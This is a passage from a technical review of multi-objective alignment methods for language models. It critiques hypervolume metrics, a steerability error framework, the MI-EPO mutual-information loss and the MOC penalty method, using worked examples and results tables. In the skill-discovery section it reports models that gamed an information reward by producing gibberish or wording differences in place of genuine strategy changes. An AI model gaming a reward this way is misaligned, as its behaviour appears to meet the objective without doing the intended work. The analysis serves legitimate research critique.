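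For each objective, Lee and colleagues take the lowest score across all the methods and weightings in a comparison and place the reference point a tenth of the range below it. This ensures that every point counts, but it also makes each method's hypervolume depend on which other methods are in the comparison. If a comparison of A and B also included a third policy whose worst score was −3 on both objectives, the reference point would move to (−3.4, −3.4) and A would overtake B.

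Xie and colleagues give no value for the reference point. Their formula is for problems in which lower values are better, so it would reward low scores if applied as written. They presumably reverse the signs first.

He et al. warn against comparing the hypervolumes for their new weightings with those in their main results, because the new weightings don't span the whole front. But missing part of a front can only lower a hypervolume, and all of theirs rose. RiC's on humor and helpfulness, for example, went from 6.7 to more than 16. A more likely explanation for the increase is the reference point used for the new weightings, (−3, −3), if the main results use a closer one.

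The units also differ. Xie and colleagues normalize each reward by its mean and variance on existing data. He and colleagues subtract a running average, divide by twice the standard deviation and add one. Dividing by twice the standard deviation instead of once would reduce a two-objective hypervolume to a quarter if everything else were equal, including the position of the reference point relative to the scores.

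Testing a method at more weightings can also raise its hypervolume but never lower it, because an extra point never shrinks the covered region. Without its middle weighting, A's hypervolume from the origin falls from 0.61 to 0.36. Comparing MORLHF at five weightings with other methods at 11, as He and colleagues did, therefore puts MORLHF at a disadvantage unrelated to its training. Hypervolumes are useful for ranking methods within a single table when all of them were evaluated the same way, but even then it's worth checking whether the order changes with a different reference point.

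### Splitting a miss into two kinds of error

None of these metrics shows in what way a response missed the request. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, provide a framework that does, though for rewriting texts rather than for weighted objectives. They represent a text as a point whose coordinates are measurable attributes, and a request as a move from the original text's position, s, to a target, t. The rewritten text ends up at y. The steering error is the distance ‖t − y‖, which they split into two parts:

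miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / ‖t − s‖

side effects = (error perpendicular to the requested direction) / ‖y − s‖

Miscalibration is the amount by which the model moved too little or too much, as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the share of the actual movement that went in directions nobody asked for.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3, and the user asks to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality. The model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.5. The steering error is the straight-line distance from the target, which is 0.22. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, or 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Side effects are the unrequested change in formality divided by the total distance moved from the original text, or 0.2/0.36 = 0.55.

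Chang and colleagues used fixed formulas to measure four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. This way, a learned scorer's errors can't be mistaken for the model's. Their test has 64 source texts, including news stories, novels and Reddit posts, with 32 requests for each. Each request specifies changes of 0.1 to 0.7 in three of the four attributes, using phrases such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". They spread the requests evenly over the possible goals because chat logs contain many requests for longer and more formal text but few for shorter and more formal text.

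The strongest Llama model tested, with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking attribute levels at random. GPT-4.1 scored 0.429. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects barely improved, and the lowest median for any model was 0.718.

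For comparison with that last figure, moves in completely random directions would have a median of about 0.91 with four attributes, so the models did better than chance, but not by much. The measure can exaggerate small errors, because a model that hardly changes a text, but changes it in the wrong direction, gets the worst possible value of 1.

In the main tests, the models always output the most likely next token, so sampling noise can't explain these errors. A likely cause is that the models link attributes that often occur together. When the prompt asked for harder text and didn't mention formality, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model usually made the text more formal as well. Its median steering error was 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. Similarly, a user who asks for more harmlessness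 might also get less detail without wanting that trade.

Rewording the prompt improved the amount of change but didn't reduce side effects. Telling the model to leave everything else alone made little difference. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, the eight-billion-parameter model reached an error of 0.404, lower than any larger model reached with one attempt. But each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

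Chang and colleagues also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, penalizing steering error. This experiment used only difficulty and formality, and each request was to change one of them, so the results aren't comparable with those above. The results from this experiment are averages over 1,024 requests.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
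| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on either part alone made the other part worse. The model trained only to avoid side effects had an average miscalibration above 1, which is worse than returning the text unchanged.

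Training on the full steering error cut that error by more than half, but side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The starting value is artificially low because the untrained model copied the source text word for word in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. Without those copies, the untrained model's average would be about 0.17, so training probably changed side effects little.

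Chang and colleagues also report that training removed the difference between requests that move the two attributes in the same direction and requests that move them in opposite directions. The gap in side effects shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because the easier requests got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322. The harder ones improved only from 0.330 to 0.317. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to control the attributes independently.

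Because the framework measures each response's error before averaging, it would detect D's coin flip. Applying it to preference weights is harder because it needs a target point for every request. Weights that specify a direction nearly provide one, whereas weights that act as exchange rates between objectives don't. With three objectives, a researcher could still test for side effects by moving weight from helpfulness to humor, keeping the weight on harmlessness fixed, and checking whether the harmlessness score changes. If the weights are exchange rates, though, even the best policy's harmlessness score may change.

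## Training responses to reveal the weights that produced them

If a model follows the requested weights closely, a reader should be able to guess from a response which weights produced it. MI-EPO, a method that Xie and colleagues published in July 2026, trains for this directly. It keeps their version of MO-ODPO and adds a loss term that makes responses to different weights easier to tell apart. They intend it to counter exploration noise, which they blame for the overlapping scores.

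### How much information a response carries

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give a general definition, which for a response Y and weights W becomes

I(Y; W) = average of log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of the response averaged over all the weights that users might request. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy ignores the weights, p(y | w) equals p(y) for every response, and the mutual information is zero. Responses also depend on the prompt X, so Xie and colleagues use the conditional form I(Y; W | X), which measures the information for each prompt and averages the results. It can be written in two ways:

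I(Y; W | X) = H(W | X) − H(W | Y, X)

I(Y; W | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | W, X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The upper line is how much reading the response reduces uncertainty about the weights. The lower line is the variety of responses across all weights, minus the variety under fixed weights.

Suppose two users ask the hunting question with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) on harmlessness and helpfulness, and the model can only refuse or answer in full. Under the ideal policy with β = 1, the first user gets a refusal 65% of the time and the second 35%. Someone who guesses from one response which user received it will be right 65% of the time, and the mutual information between response and user is 0.04 nats. With β = 0.2, these rise to 95% and 0.50 nats. The maximum for two equally likely users is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Telling apart the 11 weightings of a standard evaluation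 would take log 11, or 2.40 nats.

Xie and colleagues infer from the lower formula that raising the mutual information makes responses both more varied overall and more consistent for each request. But the mutual information would also rise if the policy only became more predictable under each set of weights.

### Splitting the objective in two

Xie and colleagues start from a broader quantity, the information that a response carries about its weights and its feedback together. The feedback on objective k, written C_k, is 1 if the response is preferred on that objective and 0 otherwise. To bring in the weights, they imagine drawing one objective, Z, at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. With weights of (0.6, 0.4), the feedback would come from the first objective 60% of the time.

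The chain rule for mutual information allows the variables to be counted one after another, each given those already counted:

I(Y; C_Z, W, Z | X) = I(Y; W | X) + I(Y; Z | X, W) + I(Y; C_Z | X, W, Z)

The middle term is zero. The model sees the weights when it writes the response but not the draw, so once the weights are known, the response carries no further information about Z. Averaging the last term over the possible draws leaves

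objective = I(Y; W | X) + w₁ I(Y; C₁ | X, W) + w₂ I(Y; C₂ | X, W) + …

The terms with C_k concern alignment with each objective, and I(Y; W | X) measures how much responses reveal about the weights, given X. Xie and colleagues also describe Z as the objective that the response emphasizes. That doesn't fit the derivation, because the middle term would not be zero if Z depended on what the response emphasized. The error has no practical effect because the algorithm never samples Z.

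### Estimating the information by guessing

Calculating mutual information exactly requires p(y | x), the probability of a response averaged over every possible set of weights. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced a cheaper estimate called InfoNCE, which works like a multiple-choice test. One of N candidates is the true match, the others are random draws known as negatives, and a scoring function assigns each candidate a probability of being the match. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true one, and

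mutual information ≥ log N − average loss

Their derivation relied on an approximation. Poole and colleagues later proved that the inequality holds without it.

In MI-EPO, the question is which weights produced a given response. The candidates are the weights that actually produced it, w⁺, and one other set, w⁻, drawn independently. The loss is then

−log σ( g(y, w⁺) − g(y, w⁻) )

where the score g(y, w) is β_w log [π(y | x, w) / π₀(y | x, w)]. The language model therefore does the guessing itself, through the probabilities it assigns to the response, and no separate classifier is necessary. The bound that Xie and colleagues print omits the constant log N. Without it, the right-hand side can never exceed zero, so the inequality holds for any policy whatsoever. A constant has no gradient, though, so training is the same either way.

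DPO has the same mathematical form, except that it compares two responses under the same weights instead of one response under two sets of weights. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used this to interpret the DPO loss as an InfoNCE estimate of the mutual information between a response and its label, preferred or rejected. Xie and colleagues use this result to turn each I(Y; C_k | X, W) into an ordinary DPO loss.

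The alignment terms resemble InfoNCE, but its guarantee doesn't apply to them, because InfoNCE requires the negative to be a random draw and the rejected response in a labelled pair is always the loser. Suppose a response counts as preferred if it outscores another random response from the same policy. A response with a middling score wins about half the time, and on average a response carries only 0.19 nats of information about its label. But a scoring function that always ranks winners above losers can bring the DPO loss to zero, which would imply 0.69 nats if the guarantee held. It's better to think of the alignment terms as DPO losses that have worked well in practice than as measurements of information.

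InfoPO's own proposal is to replace InfoNCE with a different estimator. Its loss is

−log π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)

DPO can make the preferred response less likely, because its gradient on the rejected response grows as that response's probability approaches zero. InfoPO divides that gradient by the fixed reference probability instead of the response's current probability, so the gradient stays moderate. Xiao and colleagues report better results than existing preference-training methods with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, especially on reasoning. MI-EPO uses their interpretation but keeps the DPO loss, so it has the same weakness.

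### One training step

The complete loss adds the two parts:

loss = Σ w_k × (DPO loss with objective k's label) + ½ Σ −log σ( sg[g(y, w⁺)] − g(y, w⁻) )

The left sum is over the objectives, and the right sum is over the two sampled responses. The DPO losses have their own strength parameter, β_c. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when computing the update.

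1. Draw two sets of weights, w⁺ and w⁻, from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Write w⁺ after the prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Score both responses on every objective, and label the better one separately for each.
4. Compute the DPO losses under w⁺ and add them up in proportion to the weights.
5. Compute the probability of both responses again with w⁻ in the prompt.
6. Add the new term and update the policy.

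The extra work is modest. The model generates no additional text, and only step 5 requires computation that their MO-ODPO baseline doesn't already perform.

Because of the stop-gradient, the new term can reduce the loss only by making the response less likely under w⁻. If the model wrote a response for a user who wanted 80% harmlessness, training makes that response less likely for a user who wants 30%. Without the stop-gradient, the term would also make the response more likely under w⁺, whether the response was good or bad. Xie and colleagues include the stop-gradient to prevent this overfitting to the model's own output.

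The new term never uses the reward scores. It applies to both responses in the pair, including one that lost on every objective.

### An amplifier without a direction

The new term amplifies an existing difference between the policy's responses under two sets of weights, but it can't create one. Suppose the policy refuses the hunting question half the time under both (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). A response sampled under the first weights is equally likely to be a refusal or a full answer, and the term lowers the probability of that response under the second weights. Over many samples, these changes cancel out. If the refusal rates are instead 55% and 45%, the term lowers refusals under the second weights more often than it lowers full answers, so the 45% rate falls further. By the same reasoning, the 55% rate rises.

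SAMI, an earlier method with a similar loss, trains models to follow written principles by raising the mutual information between the principles and the responses, with no labels or reward models. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) and note that it too needs at least a weak initial connection between the principles and suitable behavior, which pretraining supplied. After six updates, GPT-4 preferred a SAMI-trained Mistral 7B to the original model 66% of the time on helpfulness queries and 77% of the time on harmlessness queries. In *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), a SAMI-trained model followed principles better than a DPO-trained one in 57.5% of comparisons.

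MI-EPO's starting models may have a weaker connection between the weights in a prompt and the response, because a base model's training data probably includes many descriptions of polite and rude behavior but few prompts ending in "helpfulness 0.3". The preliminary fine-tuning on prompts with weights might help. The alignment part of the loss also helps, because it gives different weights different training targets.

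The alignment part also has to determine which responses go with which weights. Poole and colleagues point out that mutual information doesn't depend on how the variables are labelled, and *InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) gives this as a reason it makes a poor training objective by itself. A policy that gives its most harmless responses to users who ask for the least harmlessness has the same I(Y; W | X) as one that gives them to users who ask for the most. If the refusal rates in the example had started at 45% and 55%, the new term would have strengthened the wrong association.

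Xie and colleagues set β_c to 0.1 and β_w to 0.01, so the alignment part has more influence early in training. At the start, it pushes each response's log-probability with a strength of 0.05 if the objectives agree on which response is better, and 0.01 if they disagree and the weights are (0.6, 0.4). The new term pushes with a strength of 0.0025. But the alignment part uses DPO, and its push fades faster. Once the log-ratio gaps in both parts reach 50, its push on a pair where the objectives agree has fallen to about 0.0007, while the new term's is still 0.0019. A reversed association is therefore unlikely to survive, but the new term, which ignores the rewards, gains relative influence as training proceeds.

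### What one negative can certify

With a single negative, N is 2, so the estimate can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. Identifying one of 11 weightings requires 2.40 nats. *Rethinking InfoNCE* (2021) gives the bound as log(K + 1) minus the loss, where K is the number of negatives, and shows that the bound becomes tighter as K grows. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the ceiling for reinforcement learning. According to that paper, a powerful enough model should reach the ceiling after a few epochs, even when the true information is higher. Ten negatives would raise the ceiling to 2.40 nats and require more scoring of the same responses, but no extra text from the model.

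The model can still learn fine distinctions despite a low ceiling, because training draws new weights at each step and eventually compares all kinds of pairs. Van den Oord and colleagues also show that the best scoring function is the same for any number of negatives. But the loss rewards fine distinctions only weakly. Suppose a policy has three clearly different kinds of response, each covering a third of the weights. A random negative falls in the same third as the true weights only one time in three, so the best achievable loss is 0.23, compared with 0.69 for a policy that ignores the weights. Going from three kinds of response to 11 would lower the loss only from 0.23 to 0.06.

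The small β_w loosens the estimate much further. Poole and colleagues show that when the conditional probabilities are known, as they are for a language model, log p(y | w) is an optimal score, but MI-EPO multiplies it by 0.01. If a response is 150 times as likely under its own weights as under the others, and the reference model doesn't distinguish between them, a reader with access to the probabilities could identify the right weights more than 99% of the time. The loss would still be 0.67, which gives a lower bound of only 0.02 nats. With β_w = 1, the same response would give a lower bound of 0.69 nats. The value of the MI-EPO loss is therefore nearly useless as a measurement, although a small β_w does keep its effect on training gentle.

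Another weakness is that the loss treats all wrong weights alike, even those close to the requested weights. A careful answer that scores 0.7 on both harmlessness and helpfulness is the best response to the hunting question at both 45% and 55% harmlessness. If the model writes it for a request at 45% and training draws 55% as w⁻, the new term makes the answer less likely at 55%, where it is still the best response. Close pairs are common. With two objectives, about 19% of independent pairs differ by less than 0.1 in the weight on the first objective, at both Dirichlet settings Xie and colleagues used.

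The damage is limited because the pushes mostly cancel when the policy responds to two requests in the same way. Close pairs mainly add noise to the updates, but they also slowly magnify any small differences. Drawing w⁻ from beyond some minimum distance would avoid both effects and seems easy to try.

### Different words or different trade-offs

A policy could satisfy the new term by opening answers with "Sure" under one set of weights and "Certainly" under another. The text would then identify the weights even if the reward scores were the same. Reward models compute the scores from the prompt and response, so for a given prompt the scores can't contain more information about the weights than the response does, but they can contain far less.

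Researchers met this problem earlier in skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a range of behaviors without being told their purpose. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) and *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), the agent receives a random skill number and learns to behave so that the number can be inferred. *Diversity is All You Need* measures the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits, and discourages skills that differ only in their actions. The analogous choice for MI-EPO would be to measure the mutual information between the weights and the reward vector, rather than between the weights and the text.

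Distinct outcomes aren't necessarily useful. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) gives an example of two sets of skills with equal mutual information, one of which explores much better. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that skills learned by maximizing mutual information generally don't include every policy that is optimal for some reward. Maximizing mutual information alone is therefore unlikely to trace a Pareto front, even with perfect optimization.

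Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, applied skill discovery to language models. To get five different attempts at each mathematics problem, they put a strategy number from 1 to 5 before the problem and rewarded solutions that were more likely given their own number than on average across all five. They observed that the attempts tended to differ in formatting or wording rather than strategy. In some failed runs, the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each number, which made the number easy to guess. Comparing the meaning of solutions, using numerical representations from a separate model, gave no significant improvement or made results worse. Fränken and colleagues also report gibberish when a model is trained with SAMI for too long.

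The effect on quality varied. On school mathematics problems, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters became more likely to solve a problem within five attempts, without losing accuracy on single attempts. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters got worse on every measure. In a small arithmetic task, the information reward raised the chance that at least one of five attempts was correct from 79% to 90%, but accuracy on a single attempt fell from 79% to 39%. Chatbot users usually see one response, so for them the loss would far outweigh the gain.

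MI-EPO's alignment losses guard against these failures, since gibberish would lose most comparisons. The published results suggest that this worked. Xie and colleagues' plots show that the scores under different weights move apart, so the new term can't have changed only the wording.

### What the comparison with MO-ODPO compares

At β_w = 0, the new term is constant at log 2 and has no effect on training. Xie and colleagues say that MI-EPO is then equivalent to MO-ODPO. This holds for their version of MO-ODPO, which sums one DPO loss per objective. Gupta and colleagues' original, which Lee and colleagues summarize as DPO on sampled pairs, gives each pair a single label according to w·r.

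Suppose the weights are 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness. The first response in a pair scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.8. The weighted sums are 0.44 and 0.62, so the original method labels the second response as better. In the summed version, the first response wins on helpfulness with weight 0.6 and the second wins on harmlessness with weight 0.4, regardless of the size of the score differences. The table gives both losses for different values of β times the log-ratio gap in favor of the first response.

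| β × gap | Original MO-ODPO | Sum of DPO losses |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.93 |

On this pair, starting from a gap of zero, the original loss pushes the policy toward the second response without limit, while the summed loss pushes it toward the first response until the gap reaches 0.41, where σ(0.41) = 0.6.

If the baseline runs used the summed loss, as the claim of equivalence implies, the comparison isolates the effect of the mutual-information term. That makes it the more useful comparison for judging the term, but it doesn't establish that MI-EPO is better than the method Gupta and colleagues proposed.

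### Results on three tasks

Xie and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on 8,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a safety dataset, with helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues from Anthropic-HH, once with the same two objectives and once with humor as a third. In each case, they tested on 2,000 other examples. Higher is better for hypervolume (HV) and mean inner product (MIP), and lower is better for conditional reward dispersion (CRD).

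| Task | Metric | MI-EPO | MO-ODPO | Rewarded Soups | RiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two objectives | HV | 2.70 | 1.54 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| | MIP | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| | CRD | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Assistant, two objectives | HV | 1.98 | 1.68 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| | MIP | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| | CRD | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Assistant, three objectives | HV | 5.84 | 3.12 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
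| | MIP | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| | CRD | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

MI-EPO has the highest HV and MIP on all three tasks, but its lead varies a lot. On the safety task, its HV is 75% higher than MO-ODPO's, its MIP is 23% higher, and its CRD is 53% lower. On the assistant task with two objectives, its HV is 18% higher, its MIP is 6% higher, and its CRD is 9% lower. The paper's text gives the HV gain on the safety task as 68.8%, which would fit an HV of 2.60 instead of the 2.70 in its table.

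The experiments don't explain the difference. The two tasks use different models, datasets, reward models and Dirichlet settings, and the learning rate during online training was 2.5 times as high on the safety task. A stronger conflict between the objectives is unlikely to be the cause, because Lee and colleagues measured nearly identical conflict on Anthropic-HH and on BeaverTails, which is closely related to the safety dataset.

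With three objectives, HV rises by 87%, partly because HV is now a volume rather than an area. If the covered region grew equally in every direction, it would extend 23% further along each objective, compared with 32% on the two-objective safety task and 9% on the two-objective assistant task. Xie and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage becomes more pronounced as objectives are added. The two assistant runs fit that conclusion, but the safety run has the largest gain per objective despite having only two objectives.

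The CRD figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that MI-EPO works by reducing noise. If the scores were uncorrelated and equally spread, MI-EPO's CRD on the safety task would correspond to a standard deviation 17% below MO-ODPO's. The reduction would be 2% on the assistant task with two objectives and 1% with three. In the three-objective experiment, HV nearly doubled while the spread of scores under fixed weights hardly changed, so the improvement must have come almost entirely from moving the average scores. This fits the loss, which directly rewards separation between requests, better than it fits an explanation based on exploration uncertainty.

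Higher averages could mean that responses follow the weights more closely or that they are better overall. On the safety task, MIP rose by 0.19. Suppose the scores averaged over all 11 weightings had stayed the same and each score changed linearly with its weight. Then the change in each score as its weight moves from 0 to 1 would have had to grow by about 0.95, on a scale where 1 is probably the standard deviation of the original data. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the assistant task. Both increases are possible, and the separated distributions in the safety plots suggest that responses following the weights more closely explains at least some of the gain on that task, but Xie and colleagues don't split MIP into its two parts.

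With three objectives, Rewarded Soups has the lowest CRD, 0.36 compared with 0.44 for MI-EPO. Xie and colleagues attribute this to its fixed parameters for each set of weights, which avoid the variation from a model following instructions imperfectly. That explanation should apply equally to two objectives, but with two objectives Rewarded Soups has a higher CRD than both MO-ODPO and MI-EPO. Its MIP with three objectives is only 0.01, so its responses were fairly consistent but poorly matched to the requests.

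Xie and colleagues report one setting of β_w and no repeated training runs. The small differences on the two-objective assistant task, such as 0.68 against 0.64 on MIP, could plausibly disappear with another random seed, but the safety result is probably too large to disappear. Training with β_w at 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would show whether more pressure to reveal the weights keeps improving the match or starts to produce the superficial differences that Shah and colleagues saw.

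They also don't report the mutual information itself, although they could calculate it quite easily for the 11 weightings they tested. Shah and colleagues computed the average probability over their five strategies exactly, and doing the same here would take 11 scoring passes for each response. Comparing the result with how well the reward scores alone identify the weights would show how much of the added information concerns the trade-off and how much is only in the wording.

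## Penalising the distance between scores and weights

MI-EPO trains a model to respond differently to different weights and relies on its DPO losses to make those differences correct. MOC (multi-objective control) instead aims for the average score on each objective to equal the weight the user gave it. The MOC paper (He et al.) appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2025) had already tested a similar idea on agents with up to six objectives, and its four authors all worked on MOC too.

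### From a constraint to two competing terms

MOC starts from a constrained problem. For every set of weights w used in training, the policy should do as well as possible on each objective, subject to

error(w) = average over objectives of (r̄ₖ(w) − wₖ)² ≤ φ

Here r̄ₖ(w) is the average score on objective k when the prompt requests w, and φ is the tolerated error, which He and colleagues set to 0.1. With weights of (0.7, 0.3) and average scores of (1.0, 0.2), the error is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05, which is within the limit.

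Solving this exactly would require handling several objectives and a separate constraint for each of the 11 training weightings. He and colleagues therefore reduce the problem to two terms:

reward term = w·J

penalty term = −max(0, error(w) − φ)

J is the list of ordinary PPO objectives, one per reward model. Training maximises c × reward term + (1 − c) × penalty term, where c is between 0 and 1. He and colleagues acknowledge that this is a relaxation of the original problem, so the trained policy may still violate the constraint.

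### Balancing the terms at each step

MOC recomputes c throughout training rather than fixing it in advance. It uses a method that Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2009 and that Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. Each term has a gradient (g₁ or g₂), the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that term fastest. The method chooses the c that makes the combined gradient, c·g₁ + (1 − c)·g₂, as short as possible. A small step along the combined gradient improves both terms unless that gradient is zero, in which case no small step improves both.

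With two terms, the solution is a formula:

c = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², limited to the range from 0 to 1

For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 2) partly conflict. The formula gives c = 0.75 and a combined gradient of (0.5, 0.5), which improves both terms at the same rate.

Computing the gradients separately would require an extra backward pass through the model for each objective. Sener and Koltun avoid this by comparing gradients at an intermediate layer that all the tasks share. He and colleagues apply the same idea at the model's output. Both gradients contain the same expensive factor, which describes how the response's probability depends on the parameters. Leaving it out reduces each term to one number per response:

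a = Σ wₖAₖ

b = Σ (wₖ − rₖ)Aₖ

Aₖ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the response did on objective k than expected. PPO already computes it, so finding c takes only arithmetic, and one backward pass then updates the policy. When the error is within the threshold, b is zero. He and colleagues call the resulting expression an upper bound on the original one, but it isn't strictly one because their last step drops a factor that is always at least 1. That factor multiplies both numbers, so dropping it doesn't affect c.

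Reducing each gradient to a single number does more harm when the two terms disagree on a response. Gradients that partly conflict can still share a direction that improves both terms, as in the example, but two numbers with opposite signs can always be combined to give exactly zero. Under the published formula, such a response therefore has no effect on the policy.

There is also little evidence that the balancing step helps by itself. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) tested Sener and Koltun's version on a small GPT-2 model with rewards for positive sentiment and length, and found no advantage over a fixed weighted sum.

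### Fishing and gathering wood

The toy task comes from MO-Gymnasium, a library of test problems for multi-objective reinforcement learning. An agent is either in the woods or fishing, and at each of 200 steps it chooses where to go next. In He and colleagues' setup, it has a 50% chance per step of collecting one item of whichever kind the place offers. It therefore collects about 100 items however it divides its time, and the front is the straight line

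wood + fish = 100

With a weight of 0.6 on wood, gathering only wood earns a weighted sum of 60, an even split earns 50, and only fishing earns 40. This is why the PPO agents trained on weighted sums specialized.

MOC's achievement is that a single model's solutions lie close to the nine requested directions. He and colleagues count it as a success that these solutions lie on the Pareto front, but in this task every policy lies on the front on average, including one that chooses at random.

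The balancing step can explain this. Suppose the agent starts by dividing its time equally, the user requests (0.8, 0.2), and scores are measured in hundreds of items. Ignoring the threshold, both terms push toward more wood until the scores reach (0.8, 0.2). Beyond that point, the reward term still pushes toward more wood but the penalty pushes toward less, so the combined gradient is zero and training stops. An agent that started at (0.9, 0.1) would stay there, because the terms would conflict from the start.

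This front is unusually favorable to MOC. When scores are measured in hundreds of items, the front consists of exactly the points whose scores sum to one, so every requested set of weights is also an achievable pair of scores.

The weighted Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, solves the same task without a penalty. With an ideal of (1, 1) and weights of (0.8, 0.2), it selects scores of (0.8, 0.2), where both weighted shortfalls are 0.16. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends it over weighted sums because the weights give better control of the solution. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that, for finite problems, a smoothed version gives exactly one set of average scores for each set of positive weights,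 and that these scores vary continuously with the weights. The Chebyshev scalarization would have been a harder baseline to beat than the weighted sum.

### Results with Llama models

For the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on prompts from Anthropic-HH, with the usual 11 weightings. They trained low-rank adapters and loaded the model in 8-bit precision, so one 48-gigabyte GPU was enough. Higher is better for all three metrics.

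| Metric | Objectives | MOC | RiC | MORLHF | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Humor, helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |
| Kendall's tau | Humor, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Mean pairwise distance | Humor, helpfulness | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
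| | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

MOC ranks first on hypervolume and distance, but on tau MORLHF equals it on both pairs and Rewarded Soups on one.

MORLHF's hypervolumes come from only five weightings. On a quarter-circle front, adding the other six would raise its hypervolume by 11% if the reference point were at the circle's center, and by less if it were farther away. The missing weightings could therefore explain much of MOC's 13% lead over MORLHF on harmlessness and helpfulness, but they can't explain its 109% lead on humor and helpfulness. MODPO is at an even greater disadvantage in an appendix, where its hypervolume of 3.75 comes from a single model trained at equal weights.

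On humor and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume is more than twice RiC's, but its points are only 14% farther apart, so most of the gain probably comes from higher scores rather than a wider range of trade-offs. This is surprising because MOC penalizes scores that exceed the weights.

MOC had a tau of 1.00 on all four random sets of new weightings for both pairs of objectives, while RiC's tau ranged from 0.6 to 1.00. The values are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each set had only five weightings, few enough that a perfect order is fairly easy to achieve.

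The hypervolumes for the new weightings are harder to interpret.

| Objectives | MOC's lead over RiC, training weightings | MOC's lead over RiC, new weightings |
|---|---|---|
| Humor, helpfulness | 112% | 2–21% |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 10% | 35–60% |

MOC's lead over RiC is now small on the pair where it was large before, and large on the other. He and colleagues don't comment on this reversal, and they report no repeated training runs for the language models. MOC was ahead in all these comparisons, but the size of its advantage on either pair is quite uncertain.

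With three objectives (harmlessness, helpfulness and humor), MOC's hypervolume was 50.3, compared with 27.6 for RiC. MOC's control was weaker than with two objectives. For MOC, Kendall's tau between an objective's weight and its score was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humor and 0.51 for helpfulness. RiC's average over the three was lower, at 0.33.

### A target below the average response

The penalty measures the distance between the score vector and the weight vector, although He and colleagues describe it as an approximation to the difference in their directions. That difference is the distance between the two vectors after each is rescaled to length 1. The table compares the two measures when the user requests equal weights.

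| Average scores | Squared error | Penalty above the threshold | Direction difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 |
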